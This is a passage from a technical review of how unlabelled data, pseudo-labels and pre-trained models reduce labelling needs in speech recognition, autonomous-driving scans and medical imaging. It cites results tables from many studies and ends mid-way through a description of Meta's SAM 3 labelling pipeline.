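Unlabelled target audio closed 55% to 68% of the gap between the first column and the last. With transcripts from the less suitable domain, it closed 45% to 70%. Hundreds or thousands of hours of unlabelled audio helped about as much as ten hours of target transcripts, slightly more for audiobooks and slightly less for the other two. Using both worked best, by a wide margin on telephone calls.

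Hsu and colleagues report larger shares for these models, from 73% to 98%. Their baselines were pre-trained on only one domain, and two of them had word error rates above 94%. All the models used a language model built from target-domain text to choose between possible transcripts, so even the results in the first column depend partly on information about the target domain.

A small amount of unlabelled audio helped little. In another set of runs, a network pre-trained on 450 hours of TED talks and then trained on TED transcripts had a 23.1% error on audiobooks. Adding ten hours of unlabelled audiobooks to the pre-training cut the error to 21.8%, 100 hours to 18.8% and 960 hours to 13.2%. Including some audio from the same domain as the transcripts also helped. With the total fixed at 450 hours, pre-training on audiobooks alone gave a 15.7% error, and replacing a quarter of them with TED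 talks lowered it to 14.2%.

The study's headline figure, that pre-training closes 66% to 73% of the gap, comes from a much larger model. That model was pre-trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, the telephone calls and about 700 hours of recordings of volunteers reading sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows this model's errors on three sets of telephone calls.

| Training | RT03 | Switchboard | CallHome |
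|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, 960 hours of audiobook transcripts | 27.5% | 19.3% | 26.4% |
| Pre-training, 960 hours of audiobook transcripts | 13.0% | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Pre-training, 10 hours of telephone transcripts | 9.8% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Pre-training, about 300 hours of telephone transcripts | 7.7% | 4.9% | 9.9% |

The baseline in the first row had no pre-training, so the 66% to 73% includes the general benefit of pre-training on 60,000 hours of speech as well as the benefit of pre-training on telephone calls. The third row matters more to a team with a budget. Training on ten hours of transcribed target audio gave better results on all three tests than training on 960 hours of transcribed audio from elsewhere, even though both models had already been pre-trained on unlabelled target audio.

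### Web transcripts and machine transcripts

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, relies on weak labels instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. They tried to remove machine-written transcripts, which they could often identify by the lack of commas or capital letters. They tested Whisper on existing datasets without training it on any of them.

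Their main comparison tests effective robustness. Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model both had an error of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings, the domain the wav2vec model had trained on. On 13 other tests, Whisper's average error was 12.8% and the wav2vec model's was 29.3%. That model had no unlabelled audio from most of the test domains, so it is a weaker comparison than the large model of Hsu and colleagues. On tests with the same names, the large model trained on audiobook transcripts did better than Whisper on telephone calls (9.8% against 13.8% on Switchboard, and 14.6% against 17.6% on CallHome). Whisper did better on TED talks (4.0% against 5.4%) and on volunteers' readings (9.0% against 15.3%). These comparisons are rough because the two papers clean up transcripts differently before scoring them.

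Whisper also did worse than the best earlier model on recordings from the European Parliament in several languages, with an error of 13.6% against 8.1%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the earlier models had been pre-trained on this kind of recording and had more labelled data from it.

More web transcripts brought steeply diminishing returns in English:

| Hours of training audio, all languages | English word error rate |
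|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and reduced the error by one point. For less common languages, the error was still falling. Comparing across languages, Radford and colleagues estimate that the error halves for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training data, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.25 in the power law for learning curves.

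Radford and colleagues had tried to exclude machine transcripts, but three years later Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (*Granary*, 2025), at Nvidia and elsewhere, built a training set from them. They ran Whisper over about 1.06 million hours of public recordings in 25 European languages and kept 643,000 hours. They dropped recordings whose language Whisper could not identify consistently, transcripts with implausibly many or few characters for the length of the recording, and phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as the French subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada".

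The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the captions that worried Radford and colleagues came from unknown and often poor systems, whereas Koluguri and colleagues knew their teacher model and could design filters for its typical errors. Filtering helped them get slightly better results from less data. A model trained on 14,000 hours of their English transcripts had an average error of 12.57% on public tests, compared with 12.68% for the same model trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier pseudo-labelled set. In Croatian, 2,100 hours did slightly better than 2,700. All of these transcripts were machine-made, though, so the results don't show how many human transcripts the audio could replace.

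### The leading speech systems in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the public ranking that comes closest to a common test of speech recognition. On March 27, 2026, the ranking covered 86 systems. Cohere's Transcribe led on short English recordings with an average error of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for the third version of Whisper's large model. On long recordings, such as meetings and interviews, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led with 7.32%, and Whisper had 11.2%. The best system built on a self-supervised network ranked 53rd on short English recordings, but its average error across five other European languages was lower than Whisper's. According to gmagazine, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 passed Transcribe on short English recordings five weeks after Transcribe's release, with an error of 5.33%, and two smaller developers' models, ARK-ASR-3B and MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B,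 have since achieved lower errors.

Differences this small may not hold on a team's own recordings. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open models and found that the highest-scoring ones had learned quirks of the public tests. Some left out clearly spoken words that were also missing from the official transcript. Some transcribed the correct number even after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. On a test of parliamentary speech, these effects were often weaker for new speakers from the same parliament, recorded in June 2026. About 3% of the words in that test's official transcripts appear to be wrong, so a system that transcribed every word correctly would still have a measured error rate of about 3%.

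The long-recording result is probably a better predictor of performance on unfamiliar speech, because two of its datasets have licences that discourage commercial developers from training on them. First place led second by one point on that test. But a team choosing a speech system would learn more from an hour of its own carefully transcribed recordings.

### Laser scans and a growing unlabelled pool

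In driving, the gap between recorded and labelled data grows faster than in almost any other field. In an eight-hour day, a car with a laser scanner can record more than 200,000 scans, while a skilled worker can draw 3D boxes in only 100 to 200. The ONCE dataset, recorded in several Chinese cities, has about a million scans, of which 16,000 are labelled. All 5,000 labelled training scans come from sunny days, while the test scans also include rain and night. The unlabelled scans cover every condition and come in pools of 100,000, 500,000 and about a million, where each larger pool includes the smaller ones. Researchers still use these pools, for example in *GeoTeacher* (2025), a semi-supervised detector.

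The ONCE team used the pools to compare methods on one detector, SECOND. They measured mean average precision, which rewards finding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and placing boxes around them accurately. Trained on labelled data alone, SECOND scored 51.9.

| Method | 100,000 scans | 500,000 scans | About 1 million scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 51.6 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| SwAV pre-training | 52.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
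| Noisy Student | 53.0 | 55.2 | 56.6 |
| 3DIoUMatch | 54.3 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| SESS | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| Mean Teacher | 56.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 |

In Mean Teacher, the teacher is a running average of the student's recent versions, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions on differently altered versions of the same scan. SESS also trains the student to match the size and centre of each box, and 3DIoUMatch discards pseudo-labels whose boxes look inaccurate. These methods all improved as the pool of unlabelled scans grew, but basic pseudo-labelling, which used no strong distortions, got worse.

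Mean Teacher gained 4.3 points from the first 100,000 scans and another 3.8 from the next 900,000. Some of the later gain may come from longer training, because the models made five passes over the pool of 100,000 and three over the pool of one million, which is about six times as many scans processed. Nobody has labelled the whole pool, so the share of the benefit of labels that the methods captured is unknown.

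Changing the detector from SECOND to CenterPoints raised the score more than any of the semi-supervised methods did. CenterPoints scored 61.2 with the 5,000 labelled scans and no unlabelled data, mainly because it was twice as good at finding pedestrians. The semi-supervised methods might have improved CenterPoints too, but they were applied only to SECOND in this comparison.

Self-training across datasets had mixed results. With a teacher detector trained on Waymo's data, the self-training method ST3D raised the score for cars in ONCE from 32.9 to 48.3, about a third of the way to the 77.5 of a detector trained on ONCE labels. With a teacher trained on nuScenes, the score fell from 23.7 to 17.5. The nuScenes scanner has fewer laser beams, which probably made the teacher's pseudo-labels worse.

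Later methods have focused on the quality of the pseudo-labels. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that most still use hand-set rules to decide which pseudo-labels to keep. One of these methods, A-Teacher, improves its labels with information from neighbouring scans. This approach works much better when a whole recording is used.

### Labelling after the drive

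A car on the road has to recognise an object from what it has seen so far. A system that labels the recording afterwards can also use what came later. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, built such a system at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. It works in four steps:

1. A detector that sees five scans at once finds the objects in each scan.
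2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. The system collects every laser point that hit the object during the recording and decides whether the object moved.
4. For a parked car, it merges all the points and fits one box. For a moving object, it fits a box to each scan, using the scans before and after it.

On vehicles, the system scored 84.5, compared with 74.6 for the same team's detector working from single scans. Three experienced labellers also relabelled five recordings. The average labeller scored 86.5 against the official labels, and the system scored 85.4. The five recordings total only about 100 seconds of driving, so this is weak evidence that the system labels as well as a person.

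The more useful experiment tested the machine labels as training data. When Qi and colleagues trained a detector that could run in a car, 79 human-labelled recordings gave a score of 64.3. Adding 719 machine-labelled recordings raised the score to 70.0, and human labels for all 798 gave 71.2, so the machine labels closed 83% of the gap. On a power law drawn through the two human-labelled scores, 70.0 corresponds to about 510 human-labelled recordings, so the 719 machine-labelled recordings replaced roughly 430 human-labelled ones. At 100 to 200 scans per worker per day, labelling those 430 would take 430 to 860 working days. This estimate is rough because the curve is drawn through only two points, but the saving in labour is clearly large.

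There was no distribution shift in that experiment, because the 79 recordings were a random sample of the whole set. In a second experiment, a detector trained on all the human labels was tested on recordings from a new domain and scored 59.4. Training it on its own pseudo-labels for 680 recordings from that domain raised the score to 60.3, while training it on labels from the after-the-drive system raised it to 64.2. The detector was not trained on human labels for the new domain, so it is unknown how much of the gap to human labelling either method closed.

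The difference between 60.3 and 64.2 probably reflects the extra data available to the second teacher. The after-the-drive system uses later scans, taken from other angles, that the student never gets. The wildlife team could try something similar with its bursts of frames. A teacher could label the badger in the one sharp frame and pass the label to the blurred frames around it, as long as a check removes frames in which the animal has already gone.

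Tesla has also pursued automatic labelling. Teslarati's *Tesla Smart Summon patent highlights progress in 3D labeling* describes patent applications for an automated way to produce training data for Smart Summon, the feature that drives a parked car to its owner. Patent applications are poor evidence of how well a method works.

Some road conditions are too rare for a larger random pool to help much. In 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around patrol cars holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt. The cars may have recognised the closure and responded badly, so the episode doesn't show that labelling failed. But a team that wants its system to handle such scenes has to search its recordings for them, as the wildlife team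 does for polecats.

### Medical images from new clinics

The unlabelled tumour slides that helped in WILDS came from the target hospital. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unlabelled images from other places help too. Its method, REMEDIS, starts with a network trained on the labelled photographs in JFT. It then pre-trains the network on unlabelled medical images, teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Finally, it trains the network on labelled medical images. The supervised baseline is the same network without the middle step, which makes the comparison cleaner than the main one in speech.

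The study covers six tasks, each with a source and a target dataset. For example, the source skin images came from an American remote-consultation service and the target images from Australian skin cancer clinics, while the source mammograms came from Britain and the target mammograms from Chicago. The scores are ROC-AUC, except for skin conditions, where the score is the share of cases with the right condition among the model's top three.

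| Task | Baseline, no target labels | REMEDIS, no target labels | Baseline, all target labels | REMEDIS, all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.844 | 0.864 |
| Swelling of the retina | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| Bowel cancer survival | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.798 |
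| Mammograms | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.750 |

Without any target labels, REMEDIS closed 9% to 75% of the gap, with the least on skin conditions and the most on cancer in lymph nodes. The two largest gains in score were on tissue slides, for which the network had pre-trained on 50 million patches covering 32 types of cancer. The gain on the other four tasks was only about one point. The survival task is a milder test than the rest because its target data come from later patients at the same institution.

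REMEDIS is well known for the claim that it needs few target labels. With 1% to 33% of them, depending on the task, it matched the best supervised baseline trained on all of them. But where a learning curve is flat, a small gain in score is equivalent to adding many labels. On chest X-rays, the two methods' final scores differed by one point.

The number of labels needed to reach the range of clinicians' performance is a more practical measure. For chest X-rays, REMEDIS needed 1,179 labelled target images to reach the lower end of that range. The baseline needed 2,630, and a network that started from ImageNet instead of JFT needed 11,959. So training on unlabelled X-rays reduced the number of labels needed by about 1,450, and starting from JFT, the larger collection of everyday photographs, reduced it by about 9,300. The pattern was the same for bowel cancer survival, where REMEDIS needed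 43 labelled cases to reach the top of the clinicians' range, the baseline needed 380 and the ImageNet network needed 1,826. The starting network also made a large difference in the forecasts of Nechaev and colleagues.

Azizi and colleagues estimate that their method saves $32,000 to $394,000 of clinicians' time per task. Even the low end would pay for two months of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, which the saving on the satellite images in WILDS would not. In some tasks the main obstacle is time rather than money. Survival labels exist only once doctors know what happened to the patient, and collecting 645 of them took more than five years, which no labelling company could have shortened. A method that gets the same result from 43 cases as from 380 is therefore valuable even if it is expensive.

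### How the three fields compare

| Study | Shift | Unlabelled data | Share of the gap closed | Human labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (Hsu and colleagues) | New kind of recording | 450 to 2,300 hours from the target | 45–70% | About ten hours of transcripts |
| Driving (Qi and colleagues) | None | 719 recordings from the same collection | 83% | About 430 recordings |
| Driving (ONCE) | Sun to rain and night | Up to a million scans, including target conditions | Unknown | Unknown |
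| Medicine (Azizi and colleagues) | New clinics or later patients | Images from places other than the target | 9–75% | 67–99% of target labels, to match the baseline |

These shares are mostly far higher than the 13% on satellite images and the zero on camera traps, probably because the answers in speech and medicine stay the same when the domain changes. Telephone calls contain the same letters as audiobooks, and a tumour has the same label at either hospital, while a new camera site has its own mix of species. The source of the unlabelled data seems to matter less consistently. Speech used unlabelled data from the target domain and medicine used data from elsewhere, and both gained, although the medical gains without target labels were small outside tissue slides.

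The last column also depends on where a team starts. The first labels from a new domain help the most, which is why the ten hours of transcripts is a small figure. The 430 recordings is a large figure because the detector already had 79. Human labels from the target domain still helped wherever researchers added them to unlabelled data. Telephone transcripts cut the speech recognition error from 16.9% to 10.8%, and the full set of target labels raised the REMEDIS scores by 2.5 to 10.1 points.

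## Starting from a pre-trained model

In the medical studies, a better starting network often saved more labels than training on unlabelled scans did. Most teams now begin with a model trained by others on millions or billions of images, so they get much of the benefit of unlabelled or captioned data before collecting any of their own. This raises the supervised baseline, and a team's unlabelled photographs are worth using only if they add something the pre-trained model lacks.

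### What the models learned from

Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025, having trained it without labels. Siméoni and colleagues took about 17 billion public Instagram images and used automatic clustering to pick 1.689 billion that cover the range of subjects evenly. They added images similar to those in standard research datasets, along with some of the datasets themselves. During training, a student network receives several crops of each image and learns to match the features a teacher network produces. This resembles Mean Teacher, except that there are no classes to predict.

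The choice of unlabelled images made a large difference. In shorter training runs, a model trained on the raw Instagram images scored 70.1% on iNaturalist 2021, a test of plant and animal species, compared with 87.0% for one trained on the selected mixture.

The full DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate it, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses four of these with 86 to 307 million parameters. A team can freeze such a model, leaving all its weights unchanged and training only a new final layer on the team's labels. With a final layer trained on ImageNet labels, the full DINOv3 reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the final Noisy Student model. It did better on ImageNet-A (86.9% against 83.7%), and its corruption error of 19.6 was much lower.

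Image-text models such as CLIP learn from captioned images instead. The recent SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. These models can classify a photograph without any labels by comparing it with the name of each class. With a trained final layer, SigLIP 2 scored 89.1% on ImageNet and Perception Encoder 89.3%, both slightly above DINOv3. On iNaturalist 2021, DINOv3 led with 89.8%, compared with 82.7% for SigLIP 2 and 87.0% for Perception Encoder. DINOv3 learns without captions, so its strong results fit the finding of Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness came from its varied images.

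### A stronger baseline

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, tuned only on labelled data, with published results for semi-supervised methods that did not start from CLIP. It uses prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a few artificial "words" that go in front of each class name.

| Method on ImageNet | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
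| CLIP, class names only | None | 66.7% |
| CLIP, best prompt tuning | 2% | 74.0% |
| FixMatch | 10% | 71.5% |

Prompt tuning took minutes, whereas semi-supervised training took hours even on small images. Because the networks differ and CLIP had already learned from its captioned images, the table shows which route requires fewer resources from a team, but not which method makes better use of data.

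Tuning only on labelled images also avoids the problem of unseen classes, because the model never trains on the unlabelled pool. The cows on the wildlife team's memory cards, for example, could not affect a model trained this way. Lv and colleagues labelled 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, which has different classes, as the unlabelled pool. FixMatch scored 78.9% and the prompt-tuned CLIP scored 92.3%.

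### Labels alone against four semi-supervised methods

A fairer test gives both routes the same pre-trained model. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) does this on six tasks that are hard for a frozen model with a new final layer. In one task, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, such a model was right only about a third of the time. The others were naming textures, naming scenes, classifying satellite images, grading eye disease and judging distances from a car. Each task had two label counts, between one and 80 per class, giving training sets of 20 to 2,382 labels. The labelled, unlabelled and test images for each task came from the same dataset, so the study tests scarce labels, not distribution shift.

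The pre-trained models were CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Zhang and colleagues first updated all of a model's weights, then tried two methods that update only a small part. One of these, LoRA, leaves each layer's table of weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes

*Wx* + α*BAx*

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, *W* has 589,824 numbers, while *B* and *A* together have 6,144 at the smaller of the two sizes studied. The other method, AdaptFormer, inserts small trainable modules into the frozen network.

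The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 combinations of task and label count. FineSSL is a semi-supervised method designed for pre-trained models.

| Training method | CLIP, all weights | CLIP, LoRA | DINOv2, all weights | DINOv2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 47.4% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 43.7% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 47.6% |
| FlexMatch | 45.3% | 56.2% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
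| SoftMatch | 46.3% | 59.7% | 40.1% | 50.2% |
| FineSSL | 19.5% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 49.8% |
| Self-training, one teacher | 48.0% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 52.9% |
| Self-training, pooled teachers | 60.8% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 61.2% |

Updating a small part of the model on labels alone often matched or beat the four semi-supervised methods. With small updates, including AdaptFormer, the semi-supervised methods beat labels alone in three of 16 comparisons. When all the weights could change, those methods never beat labels alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage general features the model already had.

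Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On satellite images with one label per class, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP with LoRA from 59.5% to 78.7%. On the distance task with five labels per class, FixMatch lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA from 46.7% to 14.8%, which is worse than guessing among four classes. Even when SoftMatch started from a model already tuned on the labels, it ended 1.0 to 4.9 points below that model on the three tasks tested.

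The labels-only model had an advantage in this comparison because, for each small update, it had 24 combinations of settings to choose from, while the semi-supervised methods had three. Oliver and colleagues criticised the opposite imbalance, which is more common. The choice of settings can matter a lot. On the distance task with ten labels per class, DINOv2 with LoRA scored 71.7% with the full choice and 54.0% with LoRA fixed at its smaller size. SoftMatch scored 27.9% on that task, so the ranking holds there, but differences of two or three points on other tasks may not hold.

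The researchers chose all settings without labels. They used unlabelled validation images to calculate seven scores for each combination of settings, such as how well a model's predictions agree with the natural clusters in its features, and picked the combination with the best average rank. On average, its accuracy was 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Using only the best single score gave an average gap of 2.8 points, so a team that cannot spare labels for tuning could use just that score.

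### Pooling pseudo-labels from several models

Since labels alone already gave good models, Zhang and colleagues used those models as teachers:

1. Tune CLIP and DINOv2 on the labels, each once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, which gives four teachers.
2. Have each teacher name one class for every unlabelled image.
3. Turn the four votes into a soft label. If three teachers choose "badger" and one "fox", the label is 75% badger and 25% fox.
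4. Take a fresh copy of a pre-trained model and train it on these labels.

The method keeps every pseudo-label, so it needs no confidence threshold, and it takes only one round. Voting worked better than averaging the teachers' probabilities, because the teachers differ in confidence and a very confident one can dominate an average.

With a small update, the pooled labels gained 4.8 to 9.9 points over training on labels alone. Self-training with a single teacher gained at most about one point and sometimes lost accuracy, so pooling provided most of the benefit. Its lead over the best rival was sometimes small, such as 0.8 points over SoftMatch for CLIP with LoRA. On satellite images with one label per class, SoftMatch beat pooling by 12 points. With CLIP and LoRA, pooling did about two points worse than labels alone on the distance task.

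Some of the gain comes from using two pre-trained models rather than from the unlabelled images themselves, which serve to transfer the teachers' combined knowledge to one student. A team could instead run all four teachers on every new photograph and count their votes. This would need no unlabelled training data, but about four times as much computing once the system is in use. Adding more teachers brought diminishing returns, and Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four.

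### Results from 2026

Unlabelled images still help a pre-trained model considerably on everyday photographs when labels are few. In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared semi-supervised methods that all train LoRA modules on a frozen model. Their method, TriNoL, sorts unlabelled images by confidence and trains a separate module on each group. High-confidence images supply ordinary pseudo-labels, medium-confidence images supply soft ones, and low-confidence images train their module to give less confidence to its first guess.

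| Dataset and labels per class | Labels only | FixMatch | TriNoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 64.4% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 84.6% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Food-101, 2 | 61.6% | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| Food-101, 10 | 82.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

TriNoL never beat the best earlier method by a full point, and it did worse in three of the ten settings. The gap between training on labels alone and using any good semi-supervised method matters more. That gap conflicts with the averages Zhang and colleagues reported, probably because the tasks differ. Pre-trained models already distinguish dishes and everyday objects well, so the pseudo-labels are mostly right. They are poor at distinguishing images by the number of objects or the stage of eye disease, and training on the pseudo-labels passes those errors on.

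Unlabelled images can raise accuracy a lot and still save little money on labels. On Food-101, TriNoL with two labels per class was more accurate than training on ten per class without unlabelled images. If matching TriNoL took 50 labels per class, the extra 4,800 or so labels would cost about $240 at Roboflow's price per tag. On ImageNet, the semi-supervised methods that Liu and colleagues tested scored 73.1% to 74.7% with 1% of the labels, and the prompt-tuned CLIP of Lv and colleagues scored 74.0% with 2%. If the set-ups are comparable, the unlabelled images replaced about 12,800 labels, which would cost $640 at the same price.

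Unlabelled images from outside the labelled classes remain a problem for methods that use the pool. On Semi-Aves, a set of bird photographs, adding such images cut the accuracy of every method tested by 5 to 7 points. TriNoL fell from 68.0% to 61.8%, and FixMatch from 65.8% to 60.5%.

Two other papers adapt self-training to better starting models. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) notes that teachers built on DINOv2 label pixels far more accurately than older ones, and changes its rules for selecting pseudo-labels accordingly. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gets its first pseudo-labels from the class names, then trains on them together with the few human labels. It also constrains the proportion of pseudo-labels in each class, which may help prevent them from collapsing onto the common classes.

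### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pre-trained model on a team's own labels, usually updating all its weights. It tends to raise accuracy in the conditions the labels come from but can lower it elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) measured this on ten distribution shifts.

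| What the team trains | Source conditions | Average of ten shifts | Satellite images, new continents | Sketches to other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 36.6% | 79.7% |
| Final layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% | 36.8% | 80.7% |

An invented example based on their theory shows the cause. Suppose a pre-trained feature is the sum of a daytime clue *d* and a night-time clue *n*, and the correct score for "badger" is *d* + *n*. The final layer multiplies the feature by a number *v*, which starts at 0. All the labelled photographs were taken in the daytime, so *n* is always 0 in training.

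If the team trains only the final layer, *v* rises to 1 and the score is correct by day and by night. If it trains every layer, *v* and the feature's weight on *d* change together until their product reaches 1, with *v* at 0.79 and the weight at 1.27. The weight on *n* stays at 1 because no labelled photograph affects it. The score becomes *d* + 0.79*n*, which is correct for every daytime photograph but underweights the night-time clue by 21%.

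Training the final layer first avoids the problem. Once *v* is 1, the model makes no error on the daytime photographs, so further training leaves the other weights unchanged. In a real network the features are imperfect and some change is useful, but they change much less than in ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of animal photographs, the two-stage method moved them about a twentieth as far. It needs about the same amount of computing, because training the final layer takes little.

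Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test itself to decide when to stop early, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, while training only the final layer averaged 67.1%. The advantage of training only the final layer depends on good pre-trained features and a large shift between training and test images. Full fine-tuning did better, by 71% to 66%, when they started from a weaker pre-trained model. It also did better when the test images closely resembled the training images.

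*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same loss in image-text models. Another remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) uses this formula for a model that finds clothes in product photographs, and chooses α on its evaluation benchmarks. The wildlife team should choose α on photographs from its tuning cameras instead, so that the test stays fair. Limiting how far a model can move from its starting point also helped Morelli and colleagues on both WILDS tasks.

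### When labels are plentiful

Pre-training has not made self-training redundant. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) tests two ways of using ImageNet to improve an object detector for COCO. The first starts the detector from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. The second ignores those labels, has a COCO-trained teacher draw boxes on the ImageNet images, and trains a student on both datasets. All runs in the table used strong image distortions, and scores are average precision.

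| Starting point and training | 20% of COCO labels | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.7 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Random weights, self-training | 34.1 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| ImageNet model | 33.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet model, self-training | 36.0 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| Noisy Student model | 35.9 | 39.9 | 43.8 |
| Noisy Student model, self-training | 37.2 | 41.5 | 44.6 |

Pre-training helped when the detector had a fifth of the labels, but lowered the score by 1.0 point when it had all of them. Self-training on the same images, also with all the labels, raised the score by 1.3 points. In a smaller network, pre-training lowered the score by 0.7 points whether or not it used labels. Zoph and colleagues suggest that a network trained to classify objects may discard information about their position, which a detector needs. Self-training uses boxes as pseudo-labels, so it trains the network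 for detection.

Judging by the random-weights scores, the 1.3 points correspond to at least 25,000 more labelled images. This is a minimum because scores rise more slowly as labels accumulate. COCO has about seven boxes per image, so those labels would cost roughly $38,000 to $77,000 at the crowd-worker rates for finding and boxing objects. Self-training therefore looks much better value for boxes than for tags.

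A second experiment compared human labels and pseudo-labels on the same images. PASCAL, a segmentation dataset, has about 1,500 carefully labelled training images and about 9,000 more with rougher labels. Under strong distortions, adding the rougher human labels lowered the score from 85.2 to 84.8. Replacing them with pseudo-labels from a teacher model raised it to 86.7. But the teacher relied on pre-training, and without pre-training the model scored only 41.5.

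The ImageNet networks of 2020 are a weak guide to what pre-training does now. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector on top of a frozen DINOv3 and scored 65.6 on COCO, compared with 54.3 for the best self-trained detector of Zoph and colleagues. The DINOv3 detector also learned from another large set of labelled boxes. It scored 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object under six distribution shifts, so its score did not drop under shift. The finding that self-training can add to pre-training has held up better, since Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that self-training improved much stronger models.

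### Where pre-trained models are still weak

CLIP is weak on small images. Lv and colleagues tested it without labels on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and accuracy was 97.4% at 96 pixels square, 83.4% at 32 and 49.3% at 16. CLIP is built for larger images, so the program has to enlarge small ones, which blurs them. A badger at the far edge of a clearing may be no more than 32 pixels across. The best prompt tuning raised accuracy to 92.3% at 32 pixels and 77.0% at 16.

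Pre-trained features can also be weak on specialist medical images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, kept DINOv3 frozen and trained small layers on top for a range of medical tasks. Although DINOv3 had trained on ordinary images, it beat some models built for medicine on several tasks. Its features were much weaker on whole slides of tissue, electron microscope images and PET scans, which map how tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Larger versions of the model were not reliably better, so switching to one may not fix the problem.

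A pre-trained model can still work well on images taken from an unusual viewpoint. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that DINOv3 beat specialist satellite models on GEO-Bench, a set of satellite tasks, even though it used only visible colours and they used every available wavelength. It also beat a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images. Thermal cameras are probably harder, because they record heat instead of reflected light and few thermal images appear on Instagram. The wildlife team could check by training a final layer on a few hundred labelled thermal images and testing it on images from other cameras.

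If the features are poor, a team with many unlabelled scans can pre-train a model on them. *HERO* (2026), a model for tissue slides, used the DINO method and took about ten days on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, one run would cost about $15,000, not counting failed attempts. Continuing from an existing model, as Azizi and colleagues did with REMEDIS, may need less computing.

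## Labels drafted by models and checked by people

A pre-trained model can also draft labels for a team's images, which people then check instead of labelling from scratch. A draft is a pseudo-label until someone accepts or corrects it. The team then decides how much checking to pay for, rather than choosing between buying labels and using unlabelled data.

Meta used this approach to label the training data for SAM 3, which it released in November 2025. The model takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image. Each labelling task covers a pair of one image and one phrase (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A pair is positive if the image contains the object and negative if it doesn't.

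### The SAM 3 pipeline

Each pair goes through up to four steps:

1. One model suggests phrases for an image, and another drafts a mask for every object that seems to match a phrase.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it fits the phrase and covers the object cleanly.
3. A checker looks at the accepted masks and decides whether any matching object still lacks one. If none does, the pair goes into the dataset.
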